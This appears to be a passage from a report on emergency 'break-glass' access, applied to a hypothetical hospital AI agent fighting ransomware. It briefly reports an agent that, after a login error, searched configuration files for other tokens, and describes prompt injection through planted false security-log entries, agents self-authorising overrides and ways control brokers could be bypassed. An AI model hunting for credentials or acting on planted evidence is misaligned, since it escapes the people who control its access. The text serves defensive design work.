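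*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated both approaches for a fictional hospital, predicts that decision-based access would save staff much of the time they spend unblocking records. But at Sørlandet hospital, which introduced it in 2012, staff found frequent overrides cumbersome, and the system could not be fitted to everyone's work, so the hospital ended up granting wider access than it had first wanted. The users and administrators whom Hystad surveyed still described extensive use of overrides. A hospital can reduce overrides by writing better rules or by loosening the existing ones, so a fall in their number does not show which it did.

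Unnecessary restrictions cause some unnecessary overrides. The American Medical Association's *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary* (2025) discusses health systems that require break-glass access to the electronic health record (EHR) of every employee, and often to those of employees' immediate families. HIPAA does not require this. The association recommends turning the function on only for employees who ask for it, because the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients.

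The association considers break-glass useful when outside users, such as another hospital's emergency department, open sensitive records. However, it represents the doctors who have to click through the warnings, and under its proposal an employee who never learns that she can request the restriction would have less protection from curious colleagues. Still, the Norwegian logs support its main point, because people soon start clicking past a warning that appears all day.

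Before the hospital writes any emergency procedure for the AI agent, the security team could review the actions the agent has proposed over several months and make the common, low-risk ones ordinary permissions. These might include isolating a single office laptop with confirmed malware. Emergency declarations would then be rare enough for a person to read each one properly.

### An AI agent in the clinician's place

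Suppose the hospital now gives its agent the same power to override as the doctor in Porto.

The reason field would lose most of its value if an AI agent filled it in. A busy clinician has to make some effort to type a specific reason, and she knows a colleague may ask her about it. An agent can produce a specific, fluent reason for any request in seconds. Rostad and Edsberg could at least separate informative reasons from useless ones, but an agent would give informative reasons even for its mistaken requests.

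It would be better to ask the agent for claims that someone else can check. The form could require the names of the affected machines, the alerts the agent relied on, and what it expects to happen in the next ten minutes if nobody acts. A simple program could then compare those claims with the original alerts. Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, the governance scheme Wang favours, similarly separates capturing assumptions from approval, with a checkpoint for each.

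Checking claims against alerts only helps if the alerts are genuine. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides text in material that an AI model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow the attacker's wishes instead of its user's. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the access rules for AI agents that help run a large cloud provider's network. The paper lists several threats, including planted text in incident descriptions that triggers unauthorised commands.

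An attacker inside the hospital's network could use the same method by falsely recording in a security log that ransomware had reached the backup server, or that criminals had stolen the logins of the two administrators on call. If the agent believed the entry, it would cut off the backups or lock out the people who could stop the attack. Malik and colleagues clean the text that agents receive and check the values in each command. These measures can catch a hidden instruction or a command with a forbidden target, but a false alert in the correct format contains neither.

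Clinicians can be deceived as well, and Yeng and colleagues note that an attacker with an employee's login also gains that employee's ability to override. But a clinician can usually see the patient, while the agent has only information from the hospital's computers, and an attacker may control some of them.

Several agents would not necessarily make fewer mistakes than one. If each agent wrongly declared an emergency in 5% of quiet situations, and their errors were independent, two agents would both be wrong in only 0.25% of them. But two copies of the same model that read the same false log entry could both be wrong nearly as often as one. Malik and colleagues note that an AI agent may act differently when it receives identical inputs twice, so asking again can catch a random slip. Asking again helps much less against planted evidence, because every copy reads it. If a copy runs on each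 ward, one convincing false entry could lead all of them to disconnect their wards at about the same time.

The rule "when in doubt, allow" is also harder to defend here, because it assumes that wrongly granting access does less harm than wrongly refusing it. That may not be true when the access could be used to shut down a ward needlessly.

### Who else could declare the emergency

The hospital could require a signal that the agent does not produce. Decision-based access already works this way. The record opens because the patient is on the operating list, regardless of what the doctor writes. For ransomware, the signal might come from a backup system that detects thousands of files changing at once, or from decoy files that no employee has reason to touch. The agent could use the emergency permission only after two such sensors had raised an alarm.

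The sensors have to be independent of the agent in practice. If the agent can write to the system that stores their alarms, or can open an incident ticket that counts as one, it can still declare its own emergency. In Malik and colleagues' design, one permission layer can restrict an action to times when an incident is active, but that condition is only as reliable as the process for opening an incident. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to silence sensors or set them off. Even a genuine alarm shows only that something is wrong, and the agent may still choose the wrong machines.

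A second party could confirm the emergency instead. Another AI agent could answer within seconds, but it may share the first agent's weaknesses, especially if it reads the first agent's summary. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't fully handle cases where one agent's output becomes another's input. A person is slower and can easily start approving requests without scrutiny, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

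It would be better to ask the duty manager about the hospital than about the agent's reasoning. She may be unable to judge whether a pattern of network traffic indicates ransomware, but she can ring two wards and ask whether staff can open their files. The attacker probably doesn't control the phones, provided that they don't depend on the same network.

Malik and colleagues go further and bar agents from starting the approval process for the riskiest actions. Their design has three levels:

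| Level | How long it lasts | What an AI agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access, for reading and diagnosis | Indefinitely | Read only |
| Temporary elevation, for configuration changes | At most 8 hours | Act only through a playbook |
| Approval by several people, for changes to live systems | One operation | Cannot start the process |

A playbook here is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. The agent can recommend a repair, and the playbook carries it out with its own limited permissions. The design lets human operators break the glass for direct emergency access to network devices, but doesn't give agents that access.

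The bar on agents starting approvals matters even when several people have to agree. Malik and colleagues justify it on the principle that "non-deterministic actors should never be able to self-authorize high-risk operations", however good their record. There is also a practical reason. People readily approve permission prompts, so an agent that can ask as often as it likes will eventually get approval for something harmful. If only people can start approvals, at least one person has to conclude independently that the action is necessary.

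Over eight months the system recorded no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 attempts at unauthorised escalation that it detected. Malik and colleagues work for Microsoft and are evaluating their own design, and the count excludes any attempts that went undetected. The results are also better evidence that the system stops bad actions than that it permits urgent ones. An agent has access only while the person who delegated authority to it has an active session. The hospital's agent would need its permissions outside working hours, when, as Malik and colleagues concede, this requirement can cause difficulties.

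Playbooks are probably the most useful part for the hospital. Its security team could write one that isolates a ward's computers but leaves medical devices connected, and test it on a quiet weekend. But if the agent can run that playbook whenever it chooses, it is still declaring the emergency. The sensors or the duty manager would need to trigger the playbook instead.

### What it costs to wait

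Every confirmation takes time, and ransomware can keep spreading while the duty manager rings the wards. Whether to wait depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a false alarm does, and how long confirmation takes.

Let *p* be the share of the agent's declarations that are genuine, *L* the harm from each minute of delay in a real attack, and *t* the number of minutes that confirmation takes. The average cost of waiting is then *p* × *t* × *L*. Let *F* be the harm from isolating machines needlessly, and *c* the share of false declarations that confirmation catches. The average benefit is (1 − *p*) × *c* × *F*. Confirmation is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

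(1 − *p*) × *c* × *F* > *p* × *t* × *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten declarations are genuine, confirmation catches eight in ten of the false ones, and a needless isolation does as much harm as an hour's delay in a real attack. Confirmation is then worth the delay if it takes less than about five minutes. If only half of the declarations are genuine, it is worth a delay of up to 48 minutes.

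The real calculation would be more complicated. Harm doesn't build up evenly, since a minute's delay matters much more just before the ransomware reaches the intensive care unit than after it has reached every machine. The duty manager may also refuse a genuine request. And *p* can change even if the agent doesn't, because an attacker who learns how to plant convincing evidence can produce as many false declarations as he likes. A hospital that dropped confirmation because its agent had been right all year would be more vulnerable to such an attack.

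The hospital could reduce the delay by letting some actions proceed without approval. When two independent sensors agree, a playbook could immediately isolate the machines that raised the alarm, since reconnecting a few computers is fairly easy. Isolating a whole ward or disabling administrators' accounts would wait for the duty manager's approval. While she makes her calls, the agent could prepare the larger isolation so that it starts as soon as she agrees.

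The person on call might not answer, so the hospital needs to decide beforehand whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If it counts as consent after five minutes, an attacker can plant false evidence when nobody is likely to pick up. If it counts as refusal, the attacker can start a real attack at that time instead. A second person on call would reduce both risks, but the hospital would have to pay another salary or interrupt another person's night.

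## Keeping and releasing emergency credentials

Even if the duty manager confirms by phone that ransomware is spreading, isolating a ward still requires a credential that the hospital's network equipment will accept. The hospital has to store that credential where thieves can't get it but an authorised person can within minutes during an attack. A password vault is good at keeping thieves out, but a sealed emergency account is better for ensuring access in an emergency.

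### Checking a password out of a vault

Privileged access management is the set of tools and rules an organisation uses to store, release and monitor its most powerful accounts. NIST counts emergency accounts among these, along with administrators' accounts and the service accounts that programs use. These accounts often have unrestricted access, so outside attackers and malicious insiders both try to get hold of them.

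The main tool is a vault, an encrypted store that holds the passwords so that administrators don't have to know them. An administrator who needs a powerful account typically goes through five steps:

1. She signs in to the vault under her own name, with a second factor such as a security key (a small device that she plugs in or taps).
2. She asks to check out the password for a particular account and gives a reason.
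3. A second person approves or refuses the request.
4. The vault releases the password, or connects her to the system without showing it to her. Software records the session and may block certain commands.
5. When she has finished, the vault changes the password, so any copy she kept stops working.

NIST's *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* covers many of these parts, including a filter that can block commands such as those that format a disk. Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues (2018) wrote the guide as a draft, and NIST stopped developing it in 2022.

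Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* (2023, last revised March 2026) lets staff use the university's vault, CyberArk, if their normal temporary administrator access fails and a problem needs immediate action. The information security team must first confirm the emergency. Staff must change the credentials immediately after use, and the security and DevOps teams review every action within 24 hours.

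This is stricter than the override at São João hospital, where a doctor gives a reason and reads the report without waiting for anyone. The extra strictness seems reasonable, because the doctor's override opens one report, while a vault can hold the password to a whole network. But it also means nobody gets in until someone on the security team responds.

### Requiring two people

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, calls the requirement for a second person "dual authorization". Dual authorization reduces the risk from a dishonest insider, and NIST suggests rotating the duty so that two approvers are less likely to collude. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response.

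Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each person on call answers nine times out of ten, independently of the others. A hospital that needs two particular people will then reach both only 81% of the time. If any two out of three will do, the figure rises to about 97%. A failure that silenced every phone at once would remove most of the benefit of the third person.

*SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends much the same precaution. If the first approvers are unavailable, requests should go to backup approvers and then up the management chain. Approval also has to work outside business hours, when the hospital's agent is most likely to need it.

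### Accounts for when the vault or the login service is down

A vault can't help if it is offline or administrators can't sign in to it. AWS warns against emergency processes that depend on the same systems as normal access, because a single failure can then disable both. The usual remedy is a sealed emergency account, and Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS publish advice on setting one up.

| | Microsoft (Entra ID) | Google Cloud | AWS |
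|---|---|---|---|
| How many | At least two accounts | Two to five users for most organisations | One separate AWS account, with as few emergency users as possible |
| What they can do | Everything a Global Administrator can, at all times | Everything a super admin can | Switch to prepared roles in the organisation's other AWS accounts |
| What they bypass | Policies that block or restrict sign-in | Single sign-on and, for at least one user, access policies | The organisation's central login service |
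| Where the secrets are | Fireproof safes in separate places | Physical storage in several places | A credential vault for a shared password, with physical login devices near the administrators |
| How often to test | At least every 90 days | No set interval | Periodically, including during incident simulations |

The exemptions remove safeguards from an organisation's most powerful accounts because those safeguards can fail. Entra's Conditional Access policies can refuse a sign-in unless it meets certain conditions, such as coming from a device that complies with company rules. If an administrator writes one of these policies incorrectly, it may lock out everyone who could correct it. Single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services, similarly makes access depend on whichever company runs the login.

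Microsoft recommends protecting emergency accounts with a passkey, which resists phishing. It also advises against using the same login method as the ordinary administrator accounts, because a fault in that method could stop both kinds of account from working. Google recommends enrolling at least two security keys for each emergency user in case one breaks, and storing the keys in a different place from the password.

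Storing the password and security key in separate safes also gives the hospital a simple form of two-person release. If only the duty manager can open the safe that holds the password, and only the senior nurse can open the one that holds the security key, neither can use the account alone. This works when every computer in the building is down, but both people have to be there.

Google advises organisations not to rely on a software password manager for emergency accounts. But AWS accepts a vault for the emergency account's shared password, partly because the vault logs which administrator checked it out. For a hospital preparing for ransomware, Google's advice seems safer, since the attack may encrypt the server that runs the vault. AWS also offers a way to avoid shared passwords, by giving each emergency administrator a separate user whose sign-ins appear under that person's name.

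Google also advises against changing these passwords automatically, although an ordinary vault procedure ends with an automatic change. A tool that can change a super admin's password needs super admin powers, which makes it an attractive target. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends changing the credentials every 90 days, or immediately after personnel changes. An organization can follow both recommendations by having a person change the credentials by hand.

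In the drill Microsoft recommends, staff sign in with the emergency credentials, perform an administrative task, and confirm that the alert reaches the people who monitor security. They also update the list of authorised people, and they change the combination of the safe whenever someone who knew it leaves. An organisation that skips these drills may learn during a crisis that its credentials have expired or that someone has disabled the account. This advice comes from vendors, who give no figures on how often emergency sign-ins fail, but a test every quarter disrupts work less than a day locked out of the network.

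### Which accounts should disappear by themselves

NIST uses "emergency account" differently from the cloud companies, and confusing the two meanings could cause a serious mistake. In NIST's catalogue, an organisation creates an emergency account in response to a crisis, and may skip its normal authorisation process to do so quickly. Control AC-2(2) requires the system to remove or disable such accounts automatically after a set period, without waiting for an administrator.

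The account in the fireproof safe is closer to what NIST calls an account of last resort. It has to stay available, and automatic removal under AC-2(2) doesn't apply to it. A hospital that applied that control to every account with "emergency" in its name could delete the account it was keeping for a ransomware attack.

A separate control, AC-3(10), covers the audited override of access rules. NIST says an organisation may need an override when human life is threatened, for example, or when an event threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical work. The organisation decides which conditions justify an override and which roles may use it. A hospital that adopted this control would therefore still have to decide whether an AI agent can hold one of those roles.

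### How administrators get locked out

One of the lockouts on Microsoft's list can happen without an attacker or a power cut. An organisation sensibly decides that nobody should hold administrator powers permanently, so it makes each administrator "eligible" for the role, which they must activate with someone's approval. If the organisation hasn't named any approvers, Entra defaults to the administrators who are currently active. When none are active, nobody can approve the first activation, and the organisation can no longer administer its own sign-in system.

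Outages can also lock people out. For example, a mobile network failure can stop login codes from arriving. AWS gives the example of a login service that is down for four hours while somebody needs to add servers to handle a surge in traffic. The existing servers would still be running, but the people responsible for them couldn't change their settings without an emergency account.

Microsoft and AWS present these as situations to plan for, so they show how a lockout can happen, not how often. The first is still a useful warning to the hospital because each setting that contributes to it is reasonable on its own.

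### How an attacker uses a powerful account

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) describes a theft at Microsoft in which attackers got into an old test account outside the company's live systems. The account had access to an application with elevated permissions, which the attackers used to create malicious applications and reach corporate mailboxes.

Bistolfi and colleagues use the case as evidence against traditional break-glass accounts, which they describe as having "exactly this type of elevated access". The comparison is loose, because this was a leftover test account, whereas a well-kept emergency account has its credentials in a safe and triggers an alert at every sign-in. Both kinds of account have considerable power, though, and nobody uses them from day to day. An emergency account that its owners stopped testing and monitoring could easily end up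 in the same condition as the test account.

The attackers also didn't need a very powerful test account, only one that led to something more powerful. When the hospital decides how carefully to guard a credential, it should therefore consider everything someone could reach with it.

### Whether emergency accounts should hold any standing privilege

Bistolfi and colleagues argue that emergency accounts should have no standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time. The accounts could only request temporary high-level access, so a thief who stole one would gain only the ability to make that request. Several authorised people would have to approve each request. The permissions would then switch on for a short set period and switch off automatically, and the security team would get an immediate alert.

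The company that published this white paper is promoting its own system for temporary access to data, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising. But the idea is widely accepted. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* also recommends temporary credentials and just-in-time access wherever possible.

Microsoft recommends keeping the Global Administrator role permanently active on emergency accounts rather than granting it on request, because a request needs a working request system and someone to approve it. If the role had to be requested, someone using the account in an emergency could be unable to get it, like the administrators who had nobody to approve them.

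Emergency access that users must request can depend on both advance preparation and other working systems, as AWS's fallback for a failure of its login service, IAM Identity Center, shows. In AWS's *Emergency failover process*, an administrator switches on a prepared alternative login. Users then ask to join a temporary emergency group, for example by email or on Slack, and sign in once someone has added them. AWS explains that this works only while the organisation's external identity provider is still running. The organisation also has to set up the route beforehand, because a disruption may prevent anyone from creating the necessary roles. Requests sent by email or chat also need those services to be working, and they may well be among the first to fail in a ransomware attack.

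The two sides disagree largely because they have different emergencies in mind. If an attacker is moving through the network while the login service still works, a request-based system can respond quickly and leaves less for the attacker to steal. But requests can't get through if the login service is down. The hospital can use requests when the service works and keep the credentials for two permanently active accounts in safes for when it doesn't. It would then carry some of the risk that Bistolfi and colleagues describe, but only for two accounts that it tests and monitors closely.

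### Letting software hold the credential

Some administrators would give emergency powers to a program. Merill, in *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, asked readers on LinkedIn and X about assigning the Global Administrator role to a service principal, the identity under which an application signs in to Entra. The 817 votes showed no clear consensus. A social media poll is weak evidence of expert opinion, but it suggests that people seriously consider the idea even for ordinary software.

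An ordinary application follows instructions written in advance, so the main danger is that someone steals its credential. An AI agent chooses its own actions, so an attacker who plants convincing text in its inputs may be able to misuse the credential without stealing it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* addresses this problem by treating the agent as untrusted. The agent can propose changes to live systems, but a separate broker program holds the authority to make them.

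If the hospital's agent wanted to isolate a server under this design, the process would go as follows:

1. The agent submits a proposal that names the operation, the target and the exact settings.
2. An admission system checks the proposal against the hospital's policies and, if it approves, signs a certificate.
3. The broker checks that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, that the request matches it, and that the server hasn't changed too much since the approval.
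4. If every check succeeds, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that change, makes the change itself and records the outcome.

The design protects the hospital only if its systems refuse changes from everyone except the broker. If an old administrator password still worked, an agent that found it could bypass the broker. This concern is realistic because an agent at Anthropic got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

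The emergency override is a separate process in which a certified human operator signs a request and the broker checks the signature against a list of administrative keys. The broker then makes the change only if the hospital's emergency policy allows it, sends an alert and writes a permanent record. Agents have no access to the break-glass credentials, so they can't sign an override, however urgent they believe the situation is.

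The designers tested a prototype with nine kinds of attack or fault, including reused certificates and requests that didn't match their certificates. They ran 1,000 cases of each, and the broker blocked every one. The checks typically added about 0.14 seconds to a change of firewall rules on AWS, far less than the time it takes to phone a ward. But the designers simulated the faults in their own test environment, and none of the nine scenarios involved a human override.

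An attack could also make the broker refuse useful actions. The broker relies on a revocation service, which raises a counter to cancel existing certificates, and it rejects any certificate issued under an earlier count. If the broker loses contact with this service, it refuses all requests after about five seconds. Under the strictest setting, it also refuses any request whose target has changed since approval, which happened to 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. The share could be much higher in a real attack, because machines change constantly while ransomware encrypts them. The hospital could allow more change when the request is to isolate a machine, since a machine that is being encrypted needs isolating whatever else has happened to it.

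The broker does not check whether an approved action is a good idea. If a false log entry causes the admission system to classify the backup server as infected, the broker will correctly carry out a certificate to cut off the backups.

### Three ways to hold the key during a ransomware attack

The hospital could give the emergency credential to the agent, put a broker between the agent and the credential, or leave the credential with a person the agent advises.

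| What happens | The agent holds the key | A broker acts for the agent | A person holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Isolation starts in seconds | Isolation starts in seconds if policy already allows it | Isolation starts in minutes, or later if nobody answers |
| An attacker plants false evidence | The agent may act on it with the account's full powers | The agent can do only what the admission system approves | The person can check with the wards first |
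| An attacker takes control of the agent | The attacker gets the key | The attacker can submit proposals | The attacker can give bad advice |
| The broker or login service is down | The key may still work | The agent can't act | The key still works if its account is independent of both |

Letting the agent hold the emergency credential makes access faster, but it removes most of the protection of a sealed account. An agent can't retrieve a passkey from a fireproof safe, so the hospital would have to store the credential somewhere the agent could always read it. The agent would then, in effect, have a standing privilege. The account's exemption from sign-in policies would also become more dangerous, because those policies might otherwise have stopped a hijacked agent.

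The hospital could give the agent a much weaker key that can only isolate office computers. This may be a good idea, but it is closer to an ordinary permission than to emergency access. If the hospital is comfortable with the agent holding such a key all year, it doesn't need an emergency procedure for granting it.

**A broker acts for the agent.** This suits actions that the hospital can describe in advance, such as the playbook that isolates a ward's computers but leaves medical devices connected. The hospital would write a policy under which the admission system approves that playbook when two independent sensors have raised an alarm. The agent could then start the playbook without receiving the credential. The hospital would also have to maintain another critical system. If the broker went down, agents could not make any changes, and an attacker who took it over could make changes across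 the whole hospital.

**A person holds the key.** This is the slowest arrangement, and it depends on someone who may know little about networks. AWS recommends making emergency procedures as simple as possible because people follow them under stress and time pressure. The agent could prepare a short list of steps for the duty manager to compare with a printed version that the security team wrote beforehand. If the agent's list included a step missing from the printed one, such as disabling an administrator's account, she would have a clear reason to stop and call someone.

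She also has to keep the credential away from the agent. If she pastes the password into the agent's chat window to save time, the agent will have it too. Microsoft requires people to use emergency accounts from a designated secure workstation, and the hospital should make sure the agent can't read or control that machine.

Combining the broker with a sealed account would probably serve the hospital best, with the agent holding the credentials for neither. The broker would handle the isolation steps that the security team has written and tested, so the most urgent ones don't wait for a phone call. The duty manager and the senior nurse would have joint access to the sealed account, for anything the broker refuses and for times when the broker is down.

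In the broker design, target systems accept changes only from the broker, and even a human operator's override goes through it. For the sealed account to work, the hospital would therefore also have to configure its systems to accept changes directly from that account, and include that route in its quarterly test.

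## Limiting what an override allows

The sealed account in the hospital's safes can change almost anything on the network, and the broker can make any change that its policies approve. An emergency rarely requires all that power. To contain ransomware on two wards, the agent has to isolate the machines there, but it doesn't need to delete backups or read the payroll. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which refusals an emergency lifts.

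### From all-or-nothing to graded override

Medical break-glass systems have mostly either given unrestricted access in an emergency or offered no override. Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman (2020), in *Controlled BTG*, call this "all-or-nothing". Their work covers devices connected to patients and the apps that control them, where the wrong access can injure someone. They propose a "meta-policy", an extra policy that works alongside the existing ones and explicitly allows users to override them on request. They formally proved that a sample set of combined policies kept to the original goals while giving wider access in an emergency. The proof doesn't show that the goals themselves are right, so the hospital still has to choose them well.

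According to Brucker and Petritsch, business software usually handled emergencies by issuing a temporary account with very broad rights, such as "root", which can do anything on a Unix machine. This keeps emergencies apart from the everyday rules, but it makes it hard to analyse beforehand which rules will apply. Brucker and Petritsch prefer to attach overrides to individual permissions and sort those overrides into emergency levels.

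### How emergency levels work

In Brucker and Petritsch's model, a policy takes a request (who wants to do what to which resource, and in what circumstances) and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy *p* refines a policy *p′*, written *p* ⊑ *p′*, when *p′* allows every sequence of actions that *p* allows, so *p* is at least as strict as *p′*.

A policy that allows nothing refines every other policy, and every policy refines one that allows everything. Some policies can't be ordered this way. If one allows only X-rays and another allows only blood tests, neither refines the other, because each allows something the other refuses.

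The emergency levels are all the policies looser than the regular one, *p*reg:

*L* = { *p* : *p*reg ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *p*reg }

In practice a hospital would write only a few of these. Each level can be active or inactive, while the regular policy is always active. When a request arrives, the system handles it as follows:

1. It puts the active policies in order, so that a stricter policy always comes before any looser policy that it refines. The regular policy comes first.
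2. It checks the request against each policy in turn.
3. If every active policy refuses, the system denies the request.
4. Otherwise it grants the request under the first policy that allows it, which is the one closest to the regular policy, and applies that policy's obligations.
5. If the system cannot fulfil one of those obligations, it treats the answer as a denial.

In one of Brucker and Petritsch's examples, the regular policy lets only a patient update or delete their own medical record. A low emergency level lets any user read any record, as long as the user confirms the override and the system logs the access in detail. A level doesn't have to require confirmation. They mention a crisis management system that becomes more permissive during a major disaster without asking each user.

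Using the closest level keeps the obligations on a modest request modest, even when a more drastic level is also active. Activating a level never removes a right, because the stricter policies remain active underneath it. A separate policy determines who may switch levels on and off. If an AI agent is among the users, this policy needs the most careful protection, because an agent that can activate levels effectively has the permissions of the highest one.

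### Three levels for a ransomware attack

The hospital's agent can normally read security alerts and propose actions. The security team might write three emergency levels for it, each including everything in the rows above it.

| Level | What it adds | Obligations for each access | Who can activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Reading the logs of every machine | Record which log the agent opened | Two independent sensors |
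| Isolate | Isolating office computers on named wards | Save the machine's network settings and alert the duty manager | The duty manager |
| Disable | Disabling staff accounts | Get the duty manager's confirmation for that account | The duty manager and the senior nurse together |

Suppose the Read and Isolate levels are active. The agent asks to open the log of a computer in the pharmacy. The regular policy doesn't allow this but the Read level does, so the system records the access without alerting anyone. The agent then asks to isolate a computer on one of the named wards. Neither the regular policy nor the Read level allows this, but the Isolate level does, so the system grants the request and alerts the duty manager. The agent next asks to disable the account of a nurse whose login the attackers seem to be using. No active policy allows this, so the system denies the request, and the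 agent can only recommend that the duty manager and the senior nurse activate the Disable level.

The rule about unfulfilled obligations could let an attacker block containment by breaking the alerts. If the alert goes by email and the ransomware has encrypted the mail server, the system cannot alert the duty manager and must refuse to isolate anything. The rule is still a good one, because without it an attacker could break the alerts to get unrecorded access. The hospital should choose obligations that the system can fulfil during an attack, such as a text message over the mobile network and a log on a separate machine.

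The levels in the table form a sequence only because the security team nested them. Isolating machines and disabling accounts are different powers, and another hospital might put them in separate levels, each adding one power to the Read level. Both levels might also let the agent end a user's login session, with Isolate requiring only an alert and Disable requiring the duty manager's confirmation. If both are active and equally close to the regular policy, Brucker and Petritsch acknowledge that the choice between them depends on the implementation. The agent might therefore need the duty manager's confirmation to end a session in one version of the software but not in the next.

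Nesting the levels removes this ambiguity, but it can force the hospital to activate a power it doesn't need. The system could instead apply the obligations of both levels. Brucker and Petritsch designed their method partly to avoid special rules for combining obligations, but for two or three levels the rule would be simple enough.

The model also covers only emergencies that call for more access, but some call for less, such as when the hospital suspects that the attackers have taken control of the agent. Brucker and Petritsch sketch an extension for such cases, in which the system grants a request only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy denies it. A hospital that wanted some emergency levels to widen access and others to restrict it would have to decide which prevails when they conflict. It should probably be the stricter one, because otherwise an attacker who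 controlled the agent could get around the restriction by causing a second emergency.

### Other ways to grade an override

An ordinary role-based system answers a request with either grant or deny. *How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) adds a third answer, "BTG", for when the user can get access by breaking the glass. Only the part of the system that makes decisions needs major changes, so a hospital can keep its roles and most of its software. The paper also discusses how the Portuguese hospital with the restricted genetic reports was introducing the model.

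The third answer lets a system distinguish refusals that a user can override from those that are final. Brucker and Petritsch credit Rissanen and colleagues with a similar answer, "possibility-with-override", and with a technique for finding someone who can approve the override. For an AI agent, the approver is probably more useful than the extra answer, because an agent that is trying hard to finish its task has a reason to declare an emergency if it knows which refusals that would lift.

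Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues (2010), in *Access Control for Smarter Healthcare Using Policy Spaces*, sort the rules themselves into groups, which they call policy spaces. Their system checks each request in this order:

1. Denied accesses. If a rule here applies, the answer is no, and no emergency can change it.
2. Authorised accesses, which cover everyday work.
3. Planned exceptions. These apply only in stated circumstances and can carry obligations. For instance, a nurse on duty can read the data of another nurse's patient in an emergency after filling in a privacy form.
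4. Unplanned exceptions, for everything else. The system denies the request on an ordinary day and grants it in an emergency. Either way, it notifies a supervisor.

Ardagna and colleagues illustrate the order with a four-year-old boy whose injuries make a doctor suspect abuse. A police officer can read the boy's record under a planned exception for criminal investigations, and the hospital gets a notification. A social worker also needs the record, but no rule covers her, so she breaks the glass. The supervisor may then write a planned exception that lets social workers read records in later cases without breaking the glass.

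The denied accesses let a system of levels forbid some actions in every emergency. In one of the examples, medical staff can never alter their own children's health records, because doing so would not help in any emergency. The hospital could write similar denials for its agent, covering actions such as deleting backups, disconnecting medical devices and changing its own permissions. Because the system checks denials first, they would still apply even if a frightened duty manager activated every level.

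The unplanned exceptions are much less suitable for an agent. In an emergency they allow anything that no rule denies, which reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults. That may be a reasonable risk with nurses, who mostly want to treat the patient in front of them and know what would be absurd. With an agent, the security team would have to foresee every harmful action and forbid it. It would be safer to keep the other three groups and refuse whatever they don't cover.

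In a more recent design, the evidence of the emergency determines which records the clinician can see. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes a system in which patients normally control access to their records. In an emergency, the clinician signs in, identifies the patient biometrically and attaches medical devices that send readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The system applies fixed criteria to these readings to identify one or more emergency states, such as hypoxia (too little oxygen). A "relevance model", prepared in advance, links each state to labels on the patient's records. A trusted outside authority then signs a token that specifies the clinician, the patient, the permitted labels and how long the token is valid. The clinician receives only the records with matching labels.

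Muslim and Grégoire simulated six kinds of emergency with synthetic records. The system released between 4.5% and 22% of a patient's record. From a record of 500 items, it released 110 for trauma and 35 for low blood sugar. The simulation didn't test whether a doctor would have needed any of the withheld items. For example, a dangerous drug allergy might be filed under a visit to a skin clinic, and the doctor would not see it unless somebody had linked the skin clinic label to that kind of emergency.

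For ransomware, the equivalent would be a fixed table that links each kind of alarm to the machines the agent may isolate. Alarms from two wards' file servers would let the agent isolate the office computers on those wards and nothing else. An attacker who plants false evidence could still make the agent isolate machines, but only those in the table. This protection weakens if the attacker can fake several kinds of alarm. In Muslim and Grégoire's design, the scope covers everything linked to any active emergency state, so each extra state can widen it.

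### When the override unlocks actions

The overrides in Porto and Norway mostly let clinicians read records, and some ways of limiting them don't work as well for actions. Muslim and Grégoire can measure scope by the number of records released, because releasing 35 is usually a smaller intrusion than releasing 500. The number of machines isolated is a much less useful measure, because isolating the one server that handles everyone's sign-ins could do more harm than isolating a hundred laptops. The Isolate level therefore has to specify which machines it covers, as well as how many.

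Overrides for actions also exist, although the literature on them seems smaller. *Model-driven specification and enforcement of RBAC break-glass policies for process-aware information systems* (Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck, 2014) attaches the override to a task. In the paper's example, a physician draws up a treatment plan and a senior physician has to confirm it. If no senior physician is available in an emergency, a junior physician may confirm the plan. Similarly, factory workers may switch machines into an emergency state. An override works only for tasks that someone has marked as "breakable", and only for a named role or person. Every override starts a review.

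Their model could cover an AI agent, since it allows for "software-agents" as well as human users. But one of its emergency rules would be dangerous to copy. Normally the physician who draws up the plan can't also confirm it, but a break-glass policy can let her do both if she is the only senior physician available. She has at least examined the patient. If the hospital let its agent both propose and confirm an isolation, one false log entry could lead it to do both. The hospital can mark isolating a ward computer as breakable for the agent, but it should leave confirming the isolation to people.

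Some actions are easier to undo than reading. The Isolate level saves network settings so that staff can reconnect a laptop quickly, but nobody can undo a colleague's reading a diagnosis out of curiosity. A hospital could reasonably rank its levels by how hard their results are to reverse, in which case reading every log may not belong at the bottom.

The security team put it there because reading a log changes nothing. The agent, however, can use what it reads.

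### Effective permissions

Some permissions let their holder gain others. In a role-based system, anyone who can assign roles can get whatever the roles allow. Likewise, the right to edit a group's membership gives access to every right the group has, though it may look like a minor clerical task on a list of permissions.

An actor's effective permissions are everything it can reach by combining the permissions it was given. To work them out, the hospital starts with *S*₀, the set of permissions it gave the actor. It then writes down rules of the form "whoever has all the permissions in *A* can obtain permission *b*". In each round it adds whatever the rules make reachable:

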